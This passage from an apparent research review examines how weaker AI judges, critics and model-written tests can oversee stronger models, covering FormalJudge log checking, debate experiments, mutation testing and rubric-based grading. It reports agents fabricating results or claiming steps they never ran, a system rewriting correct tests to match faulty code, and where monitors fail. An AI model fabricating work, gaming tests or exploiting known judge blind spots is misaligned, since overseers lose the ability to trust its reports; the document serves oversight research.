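*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested weaker judges on stronger generators, with a more elaborate tool. The judges assessed logs of everything an AI agent did while carrying out a task with software. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if the trip involves a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on 15 March and lands on 16 March, and three hotel nights from 15 March for $300.

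1. A language model breaks the request into small questions. Did the agent book a flight? What did everything cost, and what was the budget? When does the flight arrive, and when does the hotel stay begin?
2. The pipeline answers them from the log. Ordinary code reads prices, dates and anything else in a fixed format. A language model answers the rest, and for each question it sees only the relevant part of the log.
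3. The pipeline writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language built for proving that code meets stated conditions. The total must not exceed the budget, and if there is a flight, check-in must not come before arrival.
4. Z3, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetical conditions hold, tests the facts against the rules. The cost passes, since 750 is less than 800. The dates fail, so the pipeline rejects the run.

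A judge that reads the whole log in one go might easily miss the one-day mismatch. But the rule in the example is also wrong, because it only says that the hotel must not start before the arrival day, while the user wanted it to start on that day. Z3 would pass a hotel booked from 20 March, which satisfies the rule but not the user's request. Zhou and colleagues report that the remaining failures come mainly from the language model, either when it breaks up the request or when it reads facts from the log.

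They compared the pipeline to a judge that reads the log and gives a verdict, and to one that can also write and run Python scripts. The figures below are averages over seven agents.

| Test set | What the judge has to detect | Plain judge | Judge with Python | Pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | Broken requirements in bookings and orders | 66% | 70% | 75% |
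| Deceivers | Made-up results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The judge in all three rows is Claude Opus 4.5, which is stronger than most of the agents it judged, so the table shows what the pipeline adds but gives little evidence about weak judges. The correct verdicts come from a vote among three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Oddly, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged alone on Agent-SafetyBench, it agreed with that vote only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The voters judged each run three times, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the labels may also be unreliable.

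It also isn't clear that the theorem-proving matters. Zhou and colleagues argue that a Python script checks one case while Dafny proves a property for every possible input. In this application, though, the facts are already fixed when the solver starts, so Python could check that 750 is less than 800 just as well. I suspect the gain comes from asking many small questions instead of one big one, but this is a guess, not a finding. Testing a judge that answered the same small questions and combined the answers with ordinary code would settle the matter, but the comparison did not include one.

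The test of weak judges used four sizes of Qwen2.5 as both judges and agents on the made-up results. Without the pipeline, judges were right about 78 to 85% of the time when the agent was the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 62 to 71% of the time when it was the largest (72 billion). With the pipeline, judges of every size were right 91 to 96% of the time, including when the smallest model judged the largest.

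The task helps explain how the pipeline closed such a large gap. If an agent claims to have run an analysis that it never ran, the log contains no such step, however convincing the report is. The pipeline works from the log and ignores the agent's explanations. Finding the missing step takes careful reading, which a small model can do when the questions are narrow enough. But if a larger agent ran the analysis with the wrong statistical method, nothing would be missing from the log. Zhou and colleagues also found that, among deceptions, elaborate fabrications were easier to detect than simple omissions, because fabrications leave more traces.

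### Judges who have a critic

A critic can help with mistakes that do not appear in any log by telling the judge where to look. Theorems about debate assume two debaters who argue optimally, but experiments use the models available and measure whether the judge improves.

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model gives an answer and argues for it, and the judge hears nobody else. This is roughly what happens when someone asks a chatbot to justify its own answer. In some earlier experiments, researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, even when the model would not have chosen it. This makes consultancy look worse than it is, and debate look better by comparison. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

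*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares open consultancy with a form of debate in which the critic also chooses which side to argue. A strong model proposes an answer. A second copy of it reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and makes its case. Both then speak again, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge can see the whole problem. In experiments where only the debaters can read a passage, part of the gain comes from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacks. On tasks where a weak judge could see everything, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found small gains or none.

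The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids and produce the exact output. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 for wrong answers combines the share of answers the judge called wrong that were in fact wrong with the share of all wrong answers that the judge found. A judge who accepted everything from a generator that is right 74% of the time would also be right 74% of the time, but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.42 because it never finds a wrong answer.

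| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Generator solves | Judge solves | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checks the argument: consultancy, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
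| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped a lot in three pairs and not measurably in the other two, where the data rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. Where it helped, the judge's false acceptance rate was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, and the false rejection rate was about the same. A consultant's explanations make a judge more likely to agree whether or not the answer is right. A critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

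Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the answer and that message agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94 to 99% of verdicts. A second consultant made no clear difference on one of the Qwen pairs and lowered the score by 5.6 points on the other.

### Why debate helped three judges out of five

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. The last column of the table gives the share of reviewed transcripts with a correct verdict in which the judge worked something out for itself. The gpt-oss judge did this in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. With a critic, it mostly summarised the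 two positions and picked one.

The generator–verifier gap does not explain these results, because it compares the strong model with itself, while the judge needs a critic that knows something the judge does not. In every pair, the strong model was better at judging answers than at producing them, solving 60 to 74% of the problems and judging 76 to 91% of the answers correctly. The gpt-oss-120B critic was a better judge than solver, but so was gpt-oss-20B, and the larger model had no advantage that could help the smaller one.

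Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge adopted nearly all of the critic's verdicts, so the critic's ability effectively capped the judge's score. This worked because the critic had not been trained to win arguments and was free to give its actual assessment. A judge who relied this heavily on a critic trained to win arguments could end up worse off. The experiments also tested only grading, so they don't show what would happen if the judge's verdicts were used to train the generator.

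The evidence for the two conditions comes from five pairs. Both conditions hold in the three successful pairs and fail in the other two, so the data can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Both puzzle pairs succeeded but only one of the three code pairs did, and the successful pairs also include the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues describe the first condition as a hypothesis supported by their data.

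Part of the largest gain on code also came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to be wary of the generator's defence of its answer and to work through an example before deciding. With a simpler prompt, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge did much better in consultancy and only slightly better in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as the reliable one for this pair. They did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains may also be too high.

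### How large a gap help can close

The size of the gap between judge and generator did not determine whether a critic helped. In the table, the first Qwen judge and the gpt-oss judge each solved about 9 percentage points fewer problems than their generators, but only the Qwen judge gained from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 points fewer than its generator and gained as much as the Qwen judge. Gaps on puzzles and on code aren't really comparable, though, because a judge that can't infer a puzzle's rule may still be able to see that a proposed rule doesn't fit.

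Elasky and colleagues also removed the gap between judge and generator by replacing the smaller Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model itself. This raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.84 in debate. The smaller judge with a critic (0.83) therefore did slightly better than the larger judge without one (0.81), so the critic made up for the gap in this pair, though the gap was small to begin with.

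*Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) looked for a general pattern in how oversight success depends on the models' abilities. Models played four games in which one side tries to oversee the other: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and a war game. The paper measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. It also considered nested oversight, in which a model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded most often at a given Elo gap, but in all four games the success rate fell as the overseen system got stronger. This agrees with what *Variation in Verification* found for judges without help.

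The Python script for sums and the pipeline that read agents' logs were least affected by the gap in ability between judge and model. In both, the judge's part was small enough for a weak model to do. The script for word problems and the critic on code depended on the judge's ability, and they stopped helping on the hardest problems or with the weakest judges.

### Questions without known answers

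Researchers need the right answers to count a judge's mistakes, which limits the tasks they can study. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because a program can mark them. They would like to use critics on research ideas and experimental designs, but they describe that as a hypothesis their experiments do not test.

It is unsafe to assume that a judge's false acceptance rate on solved problems will hold on unsolved ones, because the rate can vary widely with the generator. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false acceptance rate on mathematics was 32% with one generator and 83% with another, on problems chosen to be comparable. A new model answering an open question may be stronger than any generator in the measurements, and the question may be harder. Poor results carry over more safely than good ones, since a judge that misses most of a model's mistakes on exam questions is unlikely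 to catch a larger share of them on open problems.

The known answers can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a programming test set, the transcripts revealed problems whose tests did not match their descriptions. A judge who gives the right verdict on such a problem is marked wrong. Three models voted on the labels in *FORMALJUDGE*, so a judge would get no credit for noticing something that all three had missed.

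Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate on a new kind of task, users test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The second test only requires reading transcripts, but the first requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which a user with an open research question doesn't have.

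## Experiments on model-written tests as a check on stronger models

In the debate experiments on code, a good critic could give the judge an input on which the program failed, and the judge could work through it. A judge that can run code can also look for such inputs itself by writing tests, and reject the program if it fails one. The judge doesn't have to write the program, or even read it, so a weaker model might be able to test code that a stronger model wrote.

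A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give for it. To catch a bug, the judge therefore has to choose an input that triggers it and know the correct output.

### Why knowing the right answer is harder

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude models write small Python functions from short requests. One request was for a function that shortens a text to a maximum length and ends it with an ellipsis. One of the drafts works like this:

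```
def truncate(text, max_len):
    if len(text) <= max_len:
        return text
    return text[:max_len - 1] + "…"
```

With the text "hello" and a limit of 4, the function returns "hel…", which is correct because the ellipsis counts as one character. With a limit of 1, it correctly returns only the ellipsis. With a limit of 0, it returns the five-character string "hell…", because `text[:-1]` in Python means everything except the last character. Someone who tries a few ordinary limits won't find this bug.

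A script that tries a thousand random limits between 0 and 100 will almost certainly try 0, so finding the input takes only computing time here. But the script also needs the correct output for a limit of 0, and the request didn't cover that case. The function could return an empty text or stop with an error. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a given input.

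A weaker judge has more trouble working out the correct output for a test (the oracle problem) than finding inputs. A computer can produce a million inputs for any judge, but to write down the right output for a hard input, the judge has to solve the problem for that input, which it may not be able to do. If it gets the output wrong, its test rejects correct programs, and if its mistake matches the generator's, the test also accepts the bug.

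The judge can get around this by comparing programs, which doesn't require knowing the answer. If two programs for the same task give different outputs on the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. A second draft that returned an empty text at limit 0 would expose the bug above. But if both drafts contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

The judge can also state a property that every correct output has. The result of this function should never be longer than the limit, so the judge can reject "hell…" without knowing whether the right response is an empty text or an error. Stating a property takes less knowledge than stating the full answer, but a wrong program, such as one that always returns an empty text, can satisfy it.

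Or someone can supply a specification that settles the question, such as "a limit below 1 causes an error". The judge then only has to turn the rule into a test.

### Comparing a change with the code it replaces

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to look for bugs in its engineers' code changes. The system looks for tests that the old code passes and the new code fails.

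1. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, infers what the engineer meant to do, and lists ways it could go wrong.
2. For each risk, the model plants a matching bug in the old code.
3. It writes a test that the old code passes and the version with the planted bug fails.
4. The system runs the test on the engineer's actual change. If the change fails, it may contain a bug.

This method flagged 49 of 617 changes. A simpler method, which treats the change itself as the planted bug, flagged 26 of 654.

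A failed test shows only that the code's behaviour changed, and engineers usually intend to change something. To sort the failures, Meta used a set of rules and a panel of three language models, which cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team then sent engineers 41 messages asking whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of these messages pointed to real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures.

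The messages made the oracle problem easy for the engineers, who could answer a question such as "this expression used to be true and is now false, is that expected?" without reading a test. Becker and colleagues found that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. But the engineer answering had just submitted the change and knew what it was for. A judge who understands the code less well than its author can't answer as reliably. The method also needs an earlier version that behaved correctly, and a stronger model's new program has none. Becker and colleagues counted the bugs they caught but not the ones they missed, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

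### Giving the tester a specification

Haeri and Ghelichi tested how much a specification helps a model that writes tests. A Claude model wrote each function from a short request alone. Another model, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the tests without seeing the code. The researchers used a hand-written test suite that no model saw to judge which functions were correct. In the main experiment, 30 of 48 drafts for eight functions had a bug, usually a missing check for unusual input such as a limit of 0.

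When the tester had only the request, its tests caught none of the 30 bugs. With twice as many tests, it caught three. When prompted to try invalid inputs and edge cases, it caught 18. When it also had the full specification as a paragraph, it caught 27, and it caught all 30 when the specification was a list of rules with one test for each. Without a specification, it caught only two when it first planned its tests by breaking the task into separate behaviours and then wrote a test for each.

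Property-based tests caught 28 of the 30 without a specification. But two of the 15 sets of properties rejected a correct program, because the tester had decided that a function for reading Roman numerals must refuse "IIII", though the specification only ruled out invalid characters.

Haeri and Ghelichi also had Sonnet 4.6 write tests for functions written by different models, which directly compares a weaker tester with a stronger coder. For both kinds of test in the table, the tester either knew to look for edge cases or had the rules.

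| Model that wrote the function | Strength compared with the tester | Buggy drafts | Caught without the rules | Caught with the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Weaker | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same model | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Stronger | 11 | 2 | 11 |

Without the rules, the tester caught a smaller share of the bugs as the coder got stronger, and the same happened with model judges that read solutions. With the rules, the coder's strength made no difference to the share of bugs the tester caught.

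The middle column of results is unreliable. When the researchers reran the tester through a different interface, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 of the buggy drafts by Haiku and Sonnet without the rules, instead of 18. Since the results can change this much between runs, two out of 11 is weak evidence of how fast detection falls. The last column was stable in both runs.

The weaker tester won in that column, but it had the rules, while Opus, the coder, saw only the request. Many of Opus's "bugs" were failures to meet requirements it had never been given. The rules also gave the tester both the inputs to try and the expected results, as in "A limit below 1 causes an error", so whoever wrote the rules had already done the difficult part of the tester's work.

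Haeri and Ghelichi also tested whether a model could write the rules. Sonnet 4.6 wrote rules from the request, and tests based on them caught only 47% of the bugs. It had mostly restated the request, while the bugs were in what the request left out. When the prompt asked for error and boundary conditions, the resulting tests caught every bug but also rejected a third of the correct drafts. One of these rules required the Roman numeral function to reject lower-case letters, which the correct version accepts. The researchers estimate that a person would have had to add or correct five rules across the eight functions.

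The researchers chose the edge cases in the main experiment themselves, which might have favoured the method, so they repeated the experiment on six functions whose edge cases come from published standards, such as the checksum in book numbers. Tests with the rules still caught every bug, compared with 32% for tests without them. The advantage disappeared on problems from HumanEval, where only 22 of 360 programs were wrong, mostly because of errors in the algorithm. Tests with the rules caught 13 of these, and tests without them caught 14.

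The smallest testers were too weak to apply the rules correctly. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of six testers, wrote tests for the 48 drafts by Haiku and Sonnet. Without the rules, its tests rejected 22 of the 30 buggy drafts and 16 of the 18 correct ones. With the rules, they rejected 28 buggy drafts and 12 correct ones. The correct drafts were all for three functions that no model got wrong, so the two rates come from different tasks, but a tester that rejects 12 of 18 correct programs isn't much use as a judge. By contrast, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.5 rejected more than half of the correct drafts without the rules and none with them.

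### When coder and tester have the same specification

In *TestSuiteBench*, the tester has no information that the coder lacks. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, for each of 165 open-source command-line programs. Six models each wrote a complete test suite from the specification alone and, separately, wrote the program itself from the same specification.

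The researchers measured the tests with mutation testing, which plants bugs on purpose. A coding agent made an average of 74 copies of each program, each with one requirement broken. The mutation score is the share of these copies (mutants) that fail at least one of the tests being measured. The bugs were narrow. The programs' original test suites had a median of 679 tests, and 73% of the mutants failed exactly one of them.

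| Model | Mutants caught | Tests that the correct program passes | Original tests that the model's own program passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

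The first four models gave the right answer to most of their own tests, but those tests still missed between 44 and 62% of the planted bugs. Passing the best suite multiplies the odds that a program is correct, rather than a version with one planted bug, by at most 2.2. For the weakest suite, the factor is 1.2.

In this benchmark, choosing inputs was the main difficulty. Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program to run, so it could look up the right output for any input. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its suites were about a fifth of the size of the original ones. One program has a search command that must accept several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus caught the bug by testing the command with two files, but Sol missed it because it tested with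 only one.

A test can also run the buggy code but miss the bug because it checks too little. One program had to produce a script for a command shell called Elvish, and a mutant produced a script for a different shell. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but only checked that the result was long and mentioned some commands.

The oracle problem is harder in principle, but a detailed specification mostly solves it, and what remains is finding inputs that expose the bugs. More reasoning effort helps with that search. Sol caught 31.3% of the mutants at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest, which cost about five times as much.

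A judge in real use would do worse than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, Egashira and colleagues ran every test on the correct program before scoring and discarded the tests it failed. A judge checking a new program has no correct version to filter the tests with. In a suite of 600 tests of which 96% are valid, the correct program would fail about two dozen, so the judge couldn't require a program to pass every test. Second, the specifications were unusually detailed. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants given the researchers' specification and 4.0% given the documentation.

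Egashira and colleagues scored each model's tests on the planted bugs but not on other models' programs, so how well a weak tester can check a strong coder has to be estimated from the table. Suppose a strong model writes a program with ten bugs, each as hard to catch as a planted bug and caught independently of the others. Luna's tests, which catch 19% of planted bugs, would catch at least one of the ten about 88% of the time, so a weak tester can often show that a strong model's program is faulty. But the tests would usually catch only about two of the ten, and if the strong model fixed only those, the program would pass every test with about eight bugs left.

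### Tests that take the code's word for it

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) improved the choice of test inputs by telling a model which bugs its tests had missed. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite for a Python module. A program planted small bugs in the module by fixed rules and ran the tests. A critic, which could be the same model, then received a list of the bugs the tests had missed and wrote new tests to catch them. The cycle repeated for up to four rounds. No model judged the results, because each planted bug either made a test fail or did not.

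On four modules, with five runs each, the extra rounds caught an average of 78% of the bugs that the first suite had missed (uncertainty interval 59 to 94%). The study is small, and its only author discloses that an AI assistant drafted the manuscript, but Otterson published the plan for this experiment before running it. The method is attractive for a weaker judge because the list of surviving bugs shows where its tests fall short, so the judge doesn't need to notice the gaps itself.

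Every new test also had to pass on the original module, or the system deleted it, so the original code determined which behavior counted as correct. If the function that shortens texts went through this process, the system would delete a correct test that expects an error at limit 0, because the function doesn't produce one. It would keep a test that expects "hell…". Hardening a test suite in this way protects against bugs introduced later, but it can't find a bug that the stronger model has already written.

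Models make the same mistake even when no rule forces them to. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 318 functions with real bugs from 17 Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. Eleven models wrote over 100,000 tests, some after reading the buggy version and some after reading the fixed one.

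One of the functions compares two pieces of text. Java stores text in several formats, and the function should treat "abc" in one format as equal to "abc" in another, but the buggy version treats them as different. A model wrote a test requiring them to be equal after reading the fixed version, but after reading the buggy version it wrote a test requiring them to differ, which would reject the correct program.

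Haeri and Ghelichi also found that showing the tester the code can make its tests miss bugs. On 24 buggy drafts, tests written without the rules caught seven bugs when the tester had not seen the code and none when it had. With the rules, the tests caught all 24 either way. A judge that is weaker than the coder has more reason than most to trust the code, so it should write its tests before reading the code.

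Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures of a test suite, mutation score and coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), predict how many real bugs it finds. When models wrote tests from correct code, both measures ranked the models well by bugs found. The correlation between a model's mutation score and the number of real bugs its tests found was 0.86. But among test suites from a single model, the correlation was weak. When the code already contained the bug, coverage barely predicted whether the tests would find it, and the mutation score was undefined because mutation testing starts from tests that the program passes.

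These results suggest that *TestSuiteBench* is a reasonable guide to which model writes better tests, although its models worked from specifications and those in Zhao and colleagues' study worked from code. But a high mutation score gives a judge with one program and one test suite little evidence that the suite would catch the bug in that program. A wrong test can even raise the score. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's comparisons, the tests without the rules caught 95.9% of the planted bugs, and the tests with them caught 93.9%. Some of the tests without the rules wrongly expected a duration of one hour to read "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", so they failed on nearly every version of the function, including the correct one.

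### Whether tester and coder share blind spots

A tester can be useful without being better than the coder if it makes different mistakes. Otterson's study compared a Claude critic that used the same model as the tester with a critic from another company, GPT-5.6 Terra. The GPT critic's catch rate on the surviving bugs was 18 percentage points higher, but the interval runs from 4 to 35 points and most of the difference comes from a single run. Otterson's earlier analysis had found an overwhelming advantage for mixing companies, but that came from a limit on output length that cut off one model's replies. The evidence for a benefit is weak, though it agrees with the finding in the previous section that models from different families make different confident mistakes.

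*TestSuiteBench*, by Egashira and colleagues, compares the mutants that Opus, Sol and Gemini caught in a larger sample. Opus caught 54% of 12,130 mutants, and the other two together caught 550 that Opus missed, about one in ten of its misses. So weaker testers find some bugs that a stronger one overlooks. But 41% of the mutants survived all three suites, compared with the roughly 18% expected if the models' misses were unrelated. Part of this overlap must come from some bugs being hard for every model, but the reason three suites miss the same bug makes no difference to a judge.

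The HumanEval results suggest the same problem when one model writes both the program and the tests. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote seven wrong programs in total, and their own tests caught none of them, with or without the rules. Haiku's and GPT-5.3-codex's own tests caught at least 13 of their 15 wrong programs. Seven programs are too few to conclude anything, and a strong model's rare mistakes may simply be harder to catch. None of these experiments had a weaker model test the seven programs, which would have helped tell the two explanations apart.

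Iyengar warns that adding model judges can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer when the judges miss the same errors. Requiring a program to pass every test suite avoids this, because an added suite can only lead to more rejections. But each suite also brings its own wrong tests, which reject correct programs.

### Selecting programs by whether they pass

When a judge uses tests to choose among many attempts or to train the generator, it keeps the programs that pass, including wrong ones whose errors the tests miss. *Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this problem when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by retrying until something passed. It used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of small programming problems, to accept or reject programs, then ran much larger test suites to see which accepted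 programs were correct.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, many weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model the researchers tested, because wrong programs kept passing the tests. This limit is the ceiling *p*/(*p* + *q*) from the first section. The researchers also considered the harm of accepting wrong programs. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four models they examined this way was to stop after five attempts or fewer. The easy problems were solved early, and most of the programs that passed on the remaining hard problems were wrong.

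This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that a stronger generator's wrong programs pass the same tests more often, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If correct programs always pass, 81% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct and 93% of the strong model's are. The strong model's wrong programs are three times as likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them. A judge who wants a correct program therefore does better with the strong model, although the tests are less help in deciding whether a particular program is wrong.

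Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, and none of the studies above repeated their experiment with tests written by a weaker model. The *TestSuiteBench* scores suggest that such tests would miss many narrow bugs.

Wrong tests also do damage when a model repairs its program until it passes them. For Haeri and Ghelichi's duration function, the tester without the rules wrongly expected "1h 0m 0s", and none of the programs was correct after the repairs, whereas all of them were when the tester had the rules. The researchers also built a system that could revise both the program and the tests, and it sometimes rewrote a correct test to match faulty code.

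As the generator gets stronger, a failed test becomes weaker evidence that a program is wrong. Suppose the tests reject 60% of wrong programs and 33% of correct ones. Haeri and Ghelichi measured roughly these rates, on different functions, for tests without the rules. If half of the programs are correct, about a third of the rejected ones are correct, and if 90% are correct, that share rises to 83%.

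OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, described in the first section, found something similar in widely used benchmarks. Once models can solve the sound problems, the flawed ones make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A model can pass those only by doing what the flawed test requires, such as using a function name that the description never mentions. Training on such tests would reward guessing what the tests require over solving the problem. OpenAI had engineers who could read each problem and decide whether the test or the program was wrong. A weaker model that writes its own tests has to make that decision itself, which requires knowing the right answer.

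## Experiments that give the judge an answer key or rubric

Haeri and Ghelichi's weaker tester caught every bug in a stronger model's functions once it had the rules those functions had to follow. The rules were privileged information, which the judge has and the generator lacks. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, tried giving judges such information for chat answers, questions about images and Olympiad mathematics. They borrow the term from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who used it for extra material that helps a learner, such as an explanation accompanying a solution.

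An answer key or rubric lets the judge compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. Suppose a model gives the integral of ln *x* as *x*(ln *x* − 1). A judge without a key needs some calculus to check this, but a judge whose key reads *x* ln *x* − *x* only has to multiply out the bracket. It can't skip that step, because comparing the two formulas letter by letter would lead it to reject a correct answer.

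A worked solution is the most direct kind of privileged information. Rating guidelines list what a good answer should contain or avoid, so they also work for requests with no single answer. A judge may also have earlier ratings of other answers, a written description of an image, or saved search results. Search results are easy to collect, but they help only if they contain the fact in question.

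### Small graders with guidelines and solutions

In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a grader model reads a request and two responses, then picks the better response or calls a tie. One test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 requests, each with two responses and a label for the one people preferred. For this set, the grader received guidelines as privileged information, but no answer keys. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote guidelines for each of ten groups of chat and safety requests, using 20 rated responses per group. The researchers wrote one more set by hand for the hard chat and reasoning requests.

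| Grader | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1% | 92.3% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with guidelines | 94.4% | 96.6% | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.1% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 87.7% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with guidelines | 88.0% | 95.0% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |

Overall, the smaller Flash with guidelines matched Pro without them. This average slightly overstates how far Flash caught up, because the two models were already level on ordinary chat and safety. On hard chat and reasoning, where Flash was clearly weaker, the guidelines closed most of the gap. The guidelines also came largely from human ratings, and the test measures agreement with human ratings, so part of the gain comes from the grader learning what the raters like.

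Vibe-Eval is a set of 269 questions about images, with reference answers written by experts. Graders are scored by rank correlation with human judgments, which is 1 if the grader orders the pairs exactly as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Without help, Flash and Pro both scored about 0.28. The reference answer raised Flash to 0.49 and Pro to 0.57, while guidelines alone barely helped Flash and helped Pro only a little. With the reference, the guidelines and an image description together, they reached 0.58 and 0.64, which is better than a single human rater. However, the human raters also saw the reference answers, so some of the agreement may come from models and people relying on the same answers.

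The test closest to a weak judge facing a strong generator used 148 Olympiad-level problems from MathOdyssey. GPT-4 Turbo had reached the right final answer on about 10% of them. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some written with hints. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same pairs with a human-written solution to refer to, its correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71. Two small models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini Flash, did better with the solution than any larger model did without it. But a simple program that only compared final answers scored 0.60, and only the three best graders beat it, even with the full solution.

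The key did not eliminate self-preference, the tendency of a grader to favour its own answers. On Vibe-Eval, this bias alone would explain 43.3% of Pro's errors without the key and 45.5% with it. The share that a preference for longer answers would explain fell from 73.3% to 63.6%. The self-preference percentages could come from as few as 13 of 30 errors without the key and 5 of 11 with it, so neither is precise, and the number of self-preferring errors may well have fallen along with the others.

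### Cheap judges marking exams

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, asked how much a judge's ability matters once it has a marking scheme, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, read the exam papers once and extracted each question with any published official answer and marking criteria. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The same six configurations marked every answer sheet three times. Lin also had them mark an empty sheet, which got zero every time, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

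The same models wrote and marked the answers. Extra effort raised the score of Luna's answers by 0.143 of full marks, to 0.934, but did not improve Sonnet's answers. When a model used extra effort as a judge, the marks it gave changed by at most 0.006. The choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in marks, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave practically the same marks as the cheap models.

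Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions. Reliability, the share of the variation in marks that comes from the answers and not from the judges, was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 when the judges had the official answer but no criteria. When the judges had neither, reliability fell to 0.628, marks rose by 0.074, and the judges' effort mattered again.

Five of those questions had originally separated good answers from bad ones. Without the key, the judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that only the key could settle, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its original size. Judges without a key in *Variation in Verification* likewise solved the problem themselves and compared answers.

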